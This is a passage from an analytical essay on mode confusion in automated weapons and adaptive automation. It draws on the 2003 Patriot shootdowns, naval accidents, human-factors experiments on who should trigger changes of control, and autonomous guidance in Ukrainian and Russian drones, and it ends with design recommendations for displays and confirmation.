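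The Army later added more oversight to its engagement decisions. Training came to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But he reports that training had not become much longer and that operators still moved on from their posts before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents also still occurred in operational tests of new software, he reports, especially when events departed from the script. The changes he lists include no new indication of the engagement mode and no new wording for the order to ready launchers.

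### Four explanations

Misclassification is the explanation with the strongest evidence, because in both shootdowns the system or its operators mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, and neither engagement would have started otherwise. A reporter for CBS-11 News (2004), who had been embedded with a Patriot battery, independently found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. But a misclassified track need not lead to a launch, and misclassification does not explain why a missile was launched when, by Hawley's account, nobody had yet decided to fire.

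Training fills part of that gap. A director who had practised with the launchers on standby and the batteries in automatic mode might have known what the order would do, so a lack of training may partly explain the mode confusion. But the practice of using standby as a safeguard was less than two weeks old, and even a much better course before the war might not have covered it. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk substantially, because they would have had little time or information with which to override the system. That argument is strongest for the Tornado, because the battery that shot it down was cut off and had under a minute to act. It is weaker for the F/A-18, because a crew can know that its own battery is in automatic mode without any information about the target.

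Ding's own explanation starts with how the Army bought its software. Under the "waterfall" method, the customer fixes the requirements at the beginning and operators test the system near the end, when it is too late to make basic changes. He cites a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, which failed in 1991 to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the battery's computer had grown during long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

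This explanation fits the Tornado well. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the fault went uncorrected and operators' training did not mention it. For the F/A-18, Ding concedes that the false track better fits the rival "normal accidents" theory, which holds that unforeseen interactions make some accidents inevitable in systems that are very complex and react very quickly. The standby practice is also difficult for his account to explain, because commanders improvised it during the war and no earlier test could have included it. Operators consulted early on might still have asked for a better way to hold fire in automatic mode. Ding also interviewed Hawley and relies on his work, so their criticisms of the Army's purchasing process are not fully independent.

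Of the four explanations, only mode confusion accounts for how an order to prepare led to a missile launch in the F/A-18 case. It depends on Hawley's account of what the director intended. If the director did mean to fire, misclassification and unwarranted trust are enough to explain the pilot's death. Mode confusion does not explain the false track, and there is no good evidence for it in the Tornado case.

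### Misread system states on warships

Friendly fire is not by itself evidence of mode confusion, because a crew under stress can misidentify an aircraft while understanding every mode correctly. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and one of its missiles narrowly missed a second. The Navy later released its investigations into incidents during the strike group's deployment (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and the near miss to several factors, and describes the stress that an early enemy attack with drones and missiles put on crews and equipment. The case is evidence of mode confusion only if investigators establish that someone misread a mode.

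Two older naval accidents come closer to the automation surprises seen in cockpits. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Ding describes one possible reason, which the naval officer Kristen Dotterway reconstructed in 1992. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131, which another US ship had entered. The number 4474 went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received data for an aircraft that really was descending.

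If this is what happened, the crew's question was correct until the number was reassigned, and Aegis had no alert to tell them of the change. The change was indirect in the same sense as an autopilot's mode change. It affected a label and not the engagement mode, but the result resembles a mode error because the same input now meant something different. The reconstruction is uncertain. Ding mentions another explanation, that the crew misread the aircraft's decreasing range as decreasing altitude, which would point to a poor display instead of a hidden change.

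The destroyer USS John S. McCain provides firmer evidence, although no weapon was involved. In August 2017 it turned suddenly to port near the Strait of Malacca and collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, its captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode. This mode let crew members at different stations take over the steering, and they became confused about which station controlled the thrust of which propeller. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely. It also found that the crew on the bridge were acutely fatigued.

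The captain had become used to the backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the system's automated functions during sea trials. The backup mode lacked safeguards built into the normal mode. The Patriot commanders had likewise looked for a safer way to operate a system they no longer fully trusted, and their solution also had consequences that whoever gave the order did not foresee. Airline pilots who "escaped" to the panel had a milder version of the same problem.

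After the collision, the Navy surveyed crews about the type of navigation system used on the McCain and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In August 2019 it announced that it would restore physical throttles and simplify the touch screens. Ding found no evidence that operators would take part in the redesign.

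## Experiments on who should start a change of control

The captain of the USS John S. McCain chose the backup steering mode himself, and his crew still lost track of which station controlled which propeller. So having a person start a change does not ensure that everyone it affects is informed. It still seems plausible that the person who starts a change keeps better track of it than someone on whom the machine imposes it. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed systems that shift work between person and machine, but they still disagree about who should start the shift.

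In this literature, automation is "adaptable" if the operator changes its level and "adaptive" if the system does. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) groups both under "flexible autonomy". Who starts a change is a separate question from who then does the work. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) describes a drone that can land by remote control, automatically, or automatically with a veto for the operator. The paper treats the authority to choose among these as a second level of authority, above authority over the landing itself.

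The cockpit crews that Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker observed checked the modes they had selected no more reliably than the modes the automation had selected. That counts against a large advantage for changes people start themselves, but the evidence is indirect, because a pilot who has just pressed a button may know the mode without looking.

### What can trigger a system-invoked change

A system that starts changes needs a rule for when to do so. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list five kinds of trigger. The weaknesses in this table come partly from them and partly from de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*:

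| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A missile crosses a set distance from the ship | Designers must foresee the event, and the rule ignores whether the operator needs help |
| Operator's performance | Accuracy falls below a threshold | The system needs enough observations to judge |
| Operator's physiology | Brain activity suggests high workload | The body responds late, and effort can be high while performance is still good |
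| Model of the operator | The number of tracks predicts overload | The prediction ignores differences between people |
| Hybrid | Slow reactions combined with many tracks | More conditions for the operator to understand |

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify the triggers for a change in a system's behaviour separately from the kinds of change that can follow. This is useful because the same trigger could either rearrange a display or transfer a decision.

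Event triggers are the easiest to explain to an operator. De Greef and Arciszewski would usually express the time left for action on a warship as a distance. If a missile is at range *R*, closing at speed *v*, and the system takes over at range *C*, the operator has (*R* − *C*)/*v* seconds before the system takes over. A missile 12 kilometres outside the boundary and closing at 300 metres per second leaves 40 seconds. The rule covers cases the operator has missed. But de Greef and Arciszewski note that an operator may also be postponing a decision with serious consequences. A distance rule can't distinguish an overlooked track from a deliberate decision to hold fire.

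Workload is harder to detect because nobody can measure it directly. Saget and colleagues proposed inferring it from recent events in a system where one person supervises about a dozen drones guarding a simulated airbase. The system would take no commands to the drones as a sign of a routine patrol, a command in the last few minutes as a sign that the operator is correcting a problem, one recent alarm as a possible intrusion, and several as an emergency. The scheme is simple enough for an operator to predict. However, an operator who has lost track and stopped sending commands would look the same as one with nothing to do, at least until an alarm sounded. Saget and colleagues did not test the design on operators.

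### A level of automation for every track

The Dutch research organisation TNO developed one of the most detailed military schemes. The ship's computer and the operator each build their own picture of the surrounding aircraft and vessels, and the system compares the two. The division of work can then differ from one track to the next, at one of four levels:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
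| Advice | Shows its own view of the track if the operator asks |
| Consent | Points out where its view differs from the operator's |
| Veto | Acts on its own view and alerts the operator, who can intervene |
| System | Takes over the task entirely |

The first two levels leave decisions with the operator. "Consent" here is a label for signalling disagreements and does not mean the operator must approve a change of level. If the task is firing a weapon, the veto level matches an automatic engagement mode.

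Dividing control this finely lets the system take over easy tracks and leave the difficult ones to the operator, but it also gives the operator much more to know. The busiest scenario that de Greef and Arciszewski tested had 34 tracks and three tasks (classifying, identifying and engaging). If each task had its own level for each track, the operator would face 102 settings, compared with the handful of active modes on an airliner's FMA. An operator could manage this if the settings followed a simple rule, such as "the machine identifies airliners", but not if the system moved individual tracks back and forth as its estimate of workload changed.

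The first experiment tested whether the planned workload indicators made sense. Eighteen university students monitored, classified and identified the tracks around a simulated ship, and engaged any that dived towards it. The scenarios contained 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved as hostile. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. This supports using the number and type of tracks as a trigger, but the level of automation did not change during the experiment, so the results don't show how people cope with such changes.

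A second experiment used four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, each working alone at a realistic workstation. Each scenario lasted about 20 minutes and involved either air and surface threats or smuggling. The researchers compared a system that adjusted its level of automation, mainly in response to the operator's performance, with one that did not. Performance was clearly better with the adaptive system, but ratings of workload and trust did not differ. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which probably describes the same trial, reports efficiency gains of 60 per cent overall and 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects.

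These are unusually good participants for this kind of research, but there were only eight, and neither publication reports a test of whether they knew which tracks the machine was handling. The absence of side effects is therefore weak evidence about mode awareness. An officer could wrongly believe that he was responsible for identifying a track, and nothing would go wrong as long as the machine identified it correctly.

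In the runs without adaptive automation, the officers and assistants reacted more slowly and left more tracks waiting in the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous tracks, but they rated their workload no higher than in the traditional scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski think they kept their effort comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something outside it. One participant admitted that he should have given the maximum rating for much of the time, since he did not get all the work done. People who adjust their goals in this way may not ask for help, because they don't feel overloaded.

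The same behaviour is a problem for performance triggers. Warfare officers left more of the system's signals unanswered than their assistants did, apparently because their training taught them to attend to the difficult cases. A system that treated every unanswered signal as a sign of overload would take work away from officers who were prioritising sensibly.

De Greef and Arciszewski treat a growing number of differences between the machine's picture and the operator's as a sign that the operator is falling behind. They combine this measure with reaction times, partly because either measure alone is too sparse and variable. But if the machine misclassifies friendly aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003, an alert operator will disagree with it more often. A trigger that relied heavily on disagreement could then transfer authority to the machine because the operator had classified the aircraft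 correctly.

### Supervising drones with help that comes on by itself

Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger with sixteen young adults aged 18 to 28. Each supervised a simulated drone aircraft and a ground robot on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They had to identify 20 targets from the aircraft, redirect the robot when it stopped, answer radio calls and press a key whenever an enemy or unknown unit moved on the map. In an earlier experiment with no automation, people doing the same tasks noticed only 13 per cent of the movements that coincided with a flashing signal from the robot and 35 per cent of the others.

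In the main experiment, each person flew missions under three conditions. In the first, they did everything themselves. In the second, software took over identifying targets halfway through the mission. In the third, the same software came on at the same point, but only if the person had detected fewer than two of the four map changes so far. A spoken and written message announced that the software was available, and the software then stayed on until the end of the mission.

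| After the halfway point | No automation | Automation for everyone | Automation triggered by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes detected | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The workload ratings apply to whole missions. The two automated conditions differed statistically significantly on map changes and workload but not on the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that automation matched to the individual works better than automation that comes on regardless of the individual. They once give the gain in detection as 54 per cent, but a rise from 42.9 to 57.8 is about 35 per cent, which is close to the 34 per cent in their discussion.

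The evidence that the automation helped is convincing, but the evidence that the trigger helped is less so. Sixteen people each flew four missions with the trigger, and the software came on in 60 of those 64 missions. In those 60, people received the same help at the same moment as in the condition where everyone got it. Even if people in the other four missions had detected every later change, the average would have risen by less than four percentage points, and the observed difference was 15. Matching the help to the person therefore cannot explain most of the gap. Chance, or some difference between the conditions that is not described in the published procedure, may have contributed.

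The trigger was also crude because it relied on only four observations. A person who would detect 40 per cent of changes in the long run has a 52 per cent chance of detecting at least two of four, and so of reaching a threshold of 50 per cent. Someone who would detect 60 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of falling below it. More observations would reduce these errors, but even four took two and a half minutes to collect, which is longer than many air-defence engagements last.

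Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested the trigger more directly. They suspected that earlier gains from performance-triggered automation might have come simply from the level changing, which could have kept people attentive. The level changed with performance for one group and with elapsed time for the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, although the performance trigger produced significantly more changes. If that result holds, the performance trigger gave operators more changes to keep track of without helping them do the task better than timed changes did. But the study may have missed a real difference, and Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with tighter controls.

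### Relief when asking costs most

Operators who start a change of control themselves have to notice that they need help, decide what to hand over and operate a control. De Greef and Arciszewski argue that someone already overloaded would very likely neglect this additional task, which is a reason to have the system start the change. A colleague or supervisor could start it instead, but they would also need some measure of the operator's workload.

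People may also be poor judges of when they need automation. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites evidence that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their performance and workload, and that letting them choose the level of automation improves overall performance only to a limited extent. The Dutch officers fit this pattern, since their ratings stayed the same while their work piled up.

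Evidence that adaptive automation reduces workload is fairly strong. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined experiments and quasi-experiments from 2000 to 2025 in industrially relevant settings, and found reliably lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety. The benefits depended on the design. Trust was healthier when operators could see why the system had changed and could quickly override it, and when events or the operator's state triggered the change. Switching triggered by performance could erode trust, narrow operators' attention or weaken their skills if it was opaque or badly timed.

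De Greef and Arciszewski also want the automation to hand work back when things become quiet, because people with too little to do lose attention as well. An operator who does not notice this second change will commit an error of omission, leaving targets alone in the belief that the machine is still identifying them. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues could not detect such errors because the software never switched off before the mission ended. The same problem arises in driving, and *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) holds that a system returning control should leave drivers enough time to regain awareness of the situation.

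### Awareness when the operator chooses

The argument for operator-invoked change is that the person who makes a change knows, at least at that moment, that it has happened and why, without a display having to attract their attention. One way to give operators this control is a "delegation interface", through which a person assigns tasks to automation much as a supervisor would to a subordinate. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) says that such interfaces leave the user in charge of the adaptation, but that little experimental research existed on people supervising uncrewed vehicles, particularly with help from automation.

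A person who starts a change may later forget it. Degani switched on the cruise control himself and had forgotten it ten miles later. The Patriot director also gave an order himself, apparently without knowing what it would do in automatic mode. Starting a change helps a person only if they understand its effect and remember it until it matters, and both are harder when the change only arms a mode.

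Giving people a choice also doesn't necessarily improve their performance. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automation more accurately when it showed more about how it worked, but that letting them choose how much it showed was no better than a fixed setting. Because they varied information rather than control, the result is only indirect evidence on who should start a change of control.

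Advocates of system-invoked change mostly point to operators' workload at busy moments, while advocates of operator-invoked change mostly point to what operators know afterwards. Both can be right, and the balance then depends on how much time the operator has and how much harm a mistaken belief about control would do. An operator who wrongly thinks the machine is labelling targets may leave a few unlabelled, but one who wrongly thinks it needs permission to fire may allow a launch by waiting. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo likewise recommend high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information but only moderate levels for decisions, unless the automation is fully reliable.

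### When the system proposes and the person accepts

A common compromise is management by consent, in which the system proposes a change and the operator accepts or refuses it. The operator no longer has to monitor their own workload, but has to answer each proposal when the system estimates that they are overloaded. If proposals are frequent, operators may also start accepting them without thinking, which would make acceptance a poor sign of awareness.

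*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) describes a Dutch scheme in which the user sets the lowest and highest levels of automation in advance, at a quieter time, and the system moves between those limits by itself. This prevents the machine from taking responsibility the user did not want it to have. An operator who set the upper limit for engagements at "consent" would not have to check during an attack whether the system had moved to "veto". But if the limits allowed both levels, the operator would still need to know which one applied to a given track, and someone else may have set the limits on an earlier watch.

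*Designing by Degree*, a TNO study by van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to supervising fleets of uncrewed naval boats. The team first built two interfaces. In one, the automation proposed tasks and the person selected among them. In the other, the person set goals and the automation generated and carried out tasks to meet them. Two naval operations experts tried both in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat, and neither interface was clearly better throughout. The team then combined them, letting the automation gather and interpret information while a person approves sensitive actions, and two more experts assessed the result.

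Van Tuijn and colleagues list mode confusion among the design's disadvantages, because operators may misunderstand who is in control when actions can be executed in different ways. They propose setting the modes before the mission, displaying them explicitly, and allowing designers to lock critical tasks to human approval so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during the mission.

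That lock is weaker than it sounds because, in the detailed description, "human-approved" execution means that the system acts after explicit approval or when a visible countdown expires. A weapon that acted because nobody stopped the countdown would in effect be in an automatic mode. Elsewhere the same paper says that critical actions happen only after human approval, so the team may have intended a stricter rule. Operators who read the label could reasonably assume the stricter rule too. A designer can remove the ambiguity by making the system hold when the countdown ends, but a crew too busy to answer would then lose the protection the countdown was meant to provide.

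### The missing measure

These experiments measured a great deal, but not mode awareness:

| Study | Participants | What changed the level | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Greef and Arciszewski, first experiment | 18 students | Nothing; the experiment tested a possible trigger | Workload ratings |
| De Greef and Arciszewski, second experiment | 8 Dutch naval officers and assistants | Mainly the operator's performance | Performance, workload, trust |
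| Parasuraman and colleagues | 16 young adults | Missed changes on the map | Detection, speed, questions about the situation, workload |
| Ruff and colleagues | Two groups | Performance or elapsed time | Performance, number of level changes |
| Van Tuijn and colleagues | 4 naval experts | Settings chosen before the mission and the kind of action | Expert opinion |

"Situation awareness" in these studies mostly means knowledge of the world outside the system, so measuring it is a poor substitute for measuring mode awareness. Parasuraman and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley on levels of automation as evidence that adaptive automation improves situation awareness. The example questions Parasuraman and colleagues give include whether enemy troops were in a certain sector and whether the ground robot had needed a new route. A person could answer all of them correctly without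 knowing whether the software was identifying targets. Johnson's combined results cover performance, safety, workload, trust and learning, but not mode awareness. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, also set out to measure performance and workload when they varied how often the automation revised its plans.

Most of the participants were students or other young adults, and all of them worked with simulated targets. A naval officer might check the settings more carefully than a student who loses only a few points for missing a change of control, or less carefully after hours on watch. Direct comparisons of changes started by the system and by the operator are also rare. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues published one in 2006, comparing a system triggered by brain activity with one that operators switched by hand.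 De Greef and Arciszewski list it among several studies that together found that adaptive automation improved performance and situation awareness and lowered workload. Their summary again omits whether operators knew the current mode.

Researchers could fill the gap by adapting the follow-up that Ruff and colleagues recommended. In a "yoked" design, researchers pair participants so that one receives exactly the changes that the other's behaviour produced. One operator would choose when to switch the automation on and off, and the system would make the same switches at the same times for the partner. The researchers would occasionally stop the task and ask both operators which functions the machine was performing and what would change that. Because both would experience the same changes, the number or timing of changes could not explain any difference in their answers. The partner would sometimes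 receive help at a bad moment, so the design would understate the relief that a well-timed trigger can give, and researchers would have to measure that separately.

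## How far cockpit findings apply to weapons that change engagement mode

The experiments on changes of control did not measure whether operators knew which mode the system was in, so the best data on that question come from cockpits. How well those data apply to a weapon depends on what makes the weapon change mode and how its crew's work differs from flying an airliner.

### How current weapons change mode

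Patriot crews select automatic mode with a switch. The setting applies to every later engagement until somebody changes it back, so a single decision can permit many launches. Crews need automatic mode mainly against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to take part in every step. Hawley thinks imprudent use of the mode contributed to the 2003 shootdowns, but he considers a high level of automation necessary against a large salvo, because operators who tried to control each engagement closely could be overwhelmed.

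Small attack drones change mode within a single strike. This has become common in the war in Ukraine because both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. The website Trench Art reports that short-range drones began using artificial intelligence for the final approach on a large scale in 2025, and that larger fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes VGI-9, a widely used drone guidance system. The pilot steers the drone using its live video, finds a target and activates a lock-on function. The drone then flies to the selected point by itself and can hit a target moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. While the radio link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections to the drone's path.

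The LITAVR interceptor drone leaves the pilot more control. According to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, the pilot presses an "Intercept" button when the target is within about two kilometres. The drone then steers itself, but the pilot can still control its thrust and detonate it.

Long-range drones also seem to be moving toward autonomous control of the final approach. CSIS reported that this phase was mainly manual for the Lyutyi, a drone that has attacked Russian oil refineries. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's account of drones whose onboard computers switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach.

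When a drone loses its radio link, nobody commands the change of control. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* and HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* both report a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says many Ukrainian drones continue to the target the operator has marked even if the link fails. Jamming can break the link, and so can a steep dive, which can make the drone's antenna lose the satellite that carries it. A pilot who commands the dive may therefore cut off his own control, an indirect change much like the one at Bangalore.

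Some weapons change mode when they detect something. UNIAN reports Ukraine's claim that some of the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases lost their signal, continued along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says*, an expert named Beskrestnov describes the Russian V2U, which attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. He says an operator can set such a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it detects. In that mode the drone is armed, and it attacks when a camera image matches a description. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports a test in which a Swedish drone chose and bombed its own target, relying on a map that people had drawn.

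| Weapon | What starts the change | What the machine then does | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | An operator's switch to automatic mode | Launches at tracks it classifies as threats | Stop a launch, or abort a missile in flight |
| Drone with VGI-9 | The pilot's lock-on | Flies to the selected point | Make small corrections while the link lasts |
| LITAVR interceptor | The "Intercept" button | Steers to the target | Control thrust, or detonate the drone |
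| Strike drone with target lock | Loss of the link after lock-on | Continues to the marked target | Nothing, unless the link returns |
| V2U | An object that fits the description | Attacks it | Nothing, if the drone is out of contact |

The last two rows do not fit neatly into semi-automatic or automatic mode, because a person can neither authorise nor stop the shot at that point. Any human control came earlier, when someone marked a target or merely described one.

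Marking a target can also be inexact. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, note Ukraine's position that a human must make every decision to strike. But a pilot told them that when he sets a point during the approach, his guidance system, trained to recognise cars and motorcycles, adjusts to a car. This helps when a car is alone on a road, but if two vehicles stood close together, the drone might settle on the one he did not mean.

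### Where a weapon crew's work differs from a pilot's

Weapon crews usually have less time than pilots, although the ranges overlap. The Bangalore crew had ten seconds after discovering their mistake, but a crew whose airliner levels off at the wrong height in cruise can have minutes. The Tornado battery had about a minute, according to the Ministry of Defence inquiry. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides, gives rough times for a Patriot engagement: 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the missile. The total is 50 to 100 seconds.

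Drone pilots can have less time. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and locks on from one kilometre reaches its target in 36 seconds. CSIS reports that Russian portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, which the drone would cross in the last 7 to 11 seconds. If a jammer at the target cuts the link, the pilot has at most 25 to 29 seconds after lock-on to call off the strike, provided the system allows it. Signal delays of two or three seconds shorten that further.

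Airline pilots can usually undo a mode change by selecting another mode or flying by hand, then returning to the right altitude. A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight if someone realises in time that it should. Nobody can recall a drone that has lost its link. CSIS describes a planned drone that would drop a bomb by itself and then return control to the pilot for the flight home. That handover resembles an autopilot disconnecting, so the cockpit evidence on pilots who were unprepared to take over applies fairly directly.

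Weapon crews are also more spread out than airline pilots. According to Bertuccelli, one person at a Patriot console identifies targets and decides whether to engage, another fires the missile, and the battalion and the Air Force direct them from elsewhere. The links between these places can fail. The battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

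Unlike an autopilot, which follows a number that a pilot or computer has entered, a weapon acts on a judgement about what an object is. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. Mistaking automatic mode for semi-automatic is therefore more dangerous when the target is ambiguous, because a careful crew is inclined to wait and the system may fire while they do.

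No cockpit experiment described so far included an opponent. In Ukraine both sides use inflatable tanks and other decoys, and both jam radio links. Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. If losing the link triggers autonomous flight, the enemy can cause a mode change by jamming it and can choose when. An attacker might also fire a large salvo to push an air-defence crew into automatic mode before sending in something harder to classify. This is conjecture, but it follows from the reasons crews give for using automatic mode.

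Weapon crews also get less feedback after an error than pilots do. Bertuccelli lists a lack of immediate feedback among the Patriot display's problems. A drone's video stops both when the drone explodes and when a jammer cuts the signal, so its operator may never learn what it hit. A low number of reported mode errors with weapons would therefore be weak evidence that few occur.

### Which findings carry over

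These differences matter more for some cockpit findings than for others.

| Cockpit finding | Does it apply to weapons? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One input with different effects in different modes causes errors | Strongly | The cause is in the logic, which can have the same form in any machine |
| A display that looks the same in two states leaves even experts dependent on memory | Strongly | It follows from the display and the logic, whoever is watching |
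| People miss changes of mode label when they are busy | Strongly as a tendency, weakly as a percentage | Human vision and attention are the same, but the displays, tasks and training differ |
| Labels that name the behaviour help people predict it | Weakly | The test used MD-11 pilots who answered questions with the simulator stopped |
| A vibration at the wrist reveals mode changes | Weakly | Weapon crews may work in shaking vehicles or have their hands on controls |
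| Most surprises are harmless | Not at all | It depends on spare altitude, time and a controller who is watching |
| Pilots meet a surprise about once in 110 flights | Not at all | A flight is not comparable to an engagement or a watch |

It is hard to say whether weapon operators would miss more mode changes than airline pilots or fewer. Drone pilots can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, while the pilots in cockpit studies typically had hundreds of hours on their aircraft. That suggests drone pilots would miss more. But a short-range drone has only a few modes, and the pilot usually starts the most important change himself after looking at the target. Patriot crews have a harder task, with several stations and long quiet watches. The general who commissioned the study of the 2003 shootdowns described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom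 followed by one minute of panic".

The strongest findings are therefore about design faults that an engineer can demonstrate without estimating error rates. They show where a crew could go wrong, but predicting how often that will happen requires data from weapon crews.

### What the display and the orders should do

Weapon displays should combine the engagement mode and the state of the weapon in one statement of what will happen next. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley's account is right, "automatic" and "launchers on standby" were both accurate, but the director needed to know that the battery would fire as soon as its launchers were ready, and a display could show that. In the MD-11 experiment, labels of this kind, combined with a short course, improved pilots' predictions of the next target altitude. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine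 Collaboration*, also recommend showing present information with what users should expect next. They drew their 14 guidelines from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners, so the support for the guidelines is expert judgement, not a measured fall in errors.

Some drones already show the pilot part of what he needs to know about the engagement mode. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone's video feed that Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The screen shows several signal-loss messages, then a notice that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. About six seconds later the drone locks on, and "Aim" changes to "Attacking". "Attacking" describes what the drone is doing, which is better than an abbreviation for a guidance mode, but the pilot can't tell from it whether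 he can still stop the attack or what will happen if the signal fails again.

A display should also announce armed transitions and what will trigger them. An armed mode that the crew misjudged led to the MD-88's altitude error and may have led Flight 007 off course. For a drone, the announcement has to come before the change, because a pilot who has lost the link can't receive it. The VGI-9 screen shows signal strength and interference, which helps a pilot anticipate the loss. It would help more if the screen also showed what the drone would do then, such as "If signal is lost: continue to marked target".

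Every order should have one meaning, but the order to bring launchers to ready can also cause a launch. It does so in exactly one of the eight combinations of two engagement modes, two launcher states and the presence or absence of a hostile track. A program like the one that found the MD-88 flaw could search a real system's much longer list of orders and states for every such case. One repair would be for the system to hold fire after any launcher change until somebody gives a separate order to engage. The crew would lose a few seconds of automatic protection, but an order to prepare launchers could no longer cause a launch.

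Any change that removes the need for human approval should require confirmation by a person who can see what the new mode permits. Pressing the switch is weak evidence that an operator knows the result, since airline crews often failed to check even the changes they had made themselves. The confirmation should state the consequence, for example that the battery will now fire at ballistic missiles without human approval. The change should not take effect by default when a countdown expires, as the interface for uncrewed naval boats allowed. A change that restores the need for approval should take effect at once, but the system must still announce it, because the crew now has to act to defend itself.

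When a drone loses its link, the pilot may be unreachable. The pilot would therefore have to confirm at lock-on, by choosing whether the drone should continue or break off if it loses contact. VGI-9 already requires a PIN code before each mission to activate targeting. The code protects against an enemy who captures the drone, but it is entered too early to give the pilot any information about a particular target.

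The people who give orders need to see the same mode information as those at the console. The Patriot director and the batteries were in different places, and sailors on the USS John S. McCain lost track of who controlled what even though they were aboard one ship. A shared display needs a data link, which the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked, so the display should show when each battery last reported its mode. Otherwise a battalion might rely on outdated information.

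Jalaeian and colleagues also advise making important signals differ from others in several ways at once, such as colour and shape, and using different senses so that one signal does not mask another. For weapons, this supports reserving one distinctive signal to show that approval is no longer required. The experiments on touch suggest caution about using vibration for this signal, since other vibration can mask it.

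### The objection that confirmation costs time

Air defenders have a serious objection to confirmation. Crews use automatic mode because they are short of time, and a request for confirmation would arrive when they are busiest. Bertuccelli gives flight times of only three to four minutes for the Al Samoud, an Iraqi ballistic missile. By his comparison, failing to launch might lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. On those figures, a delay that let even one warhead through could lead to more deaths than many mistaken shootdowns would.

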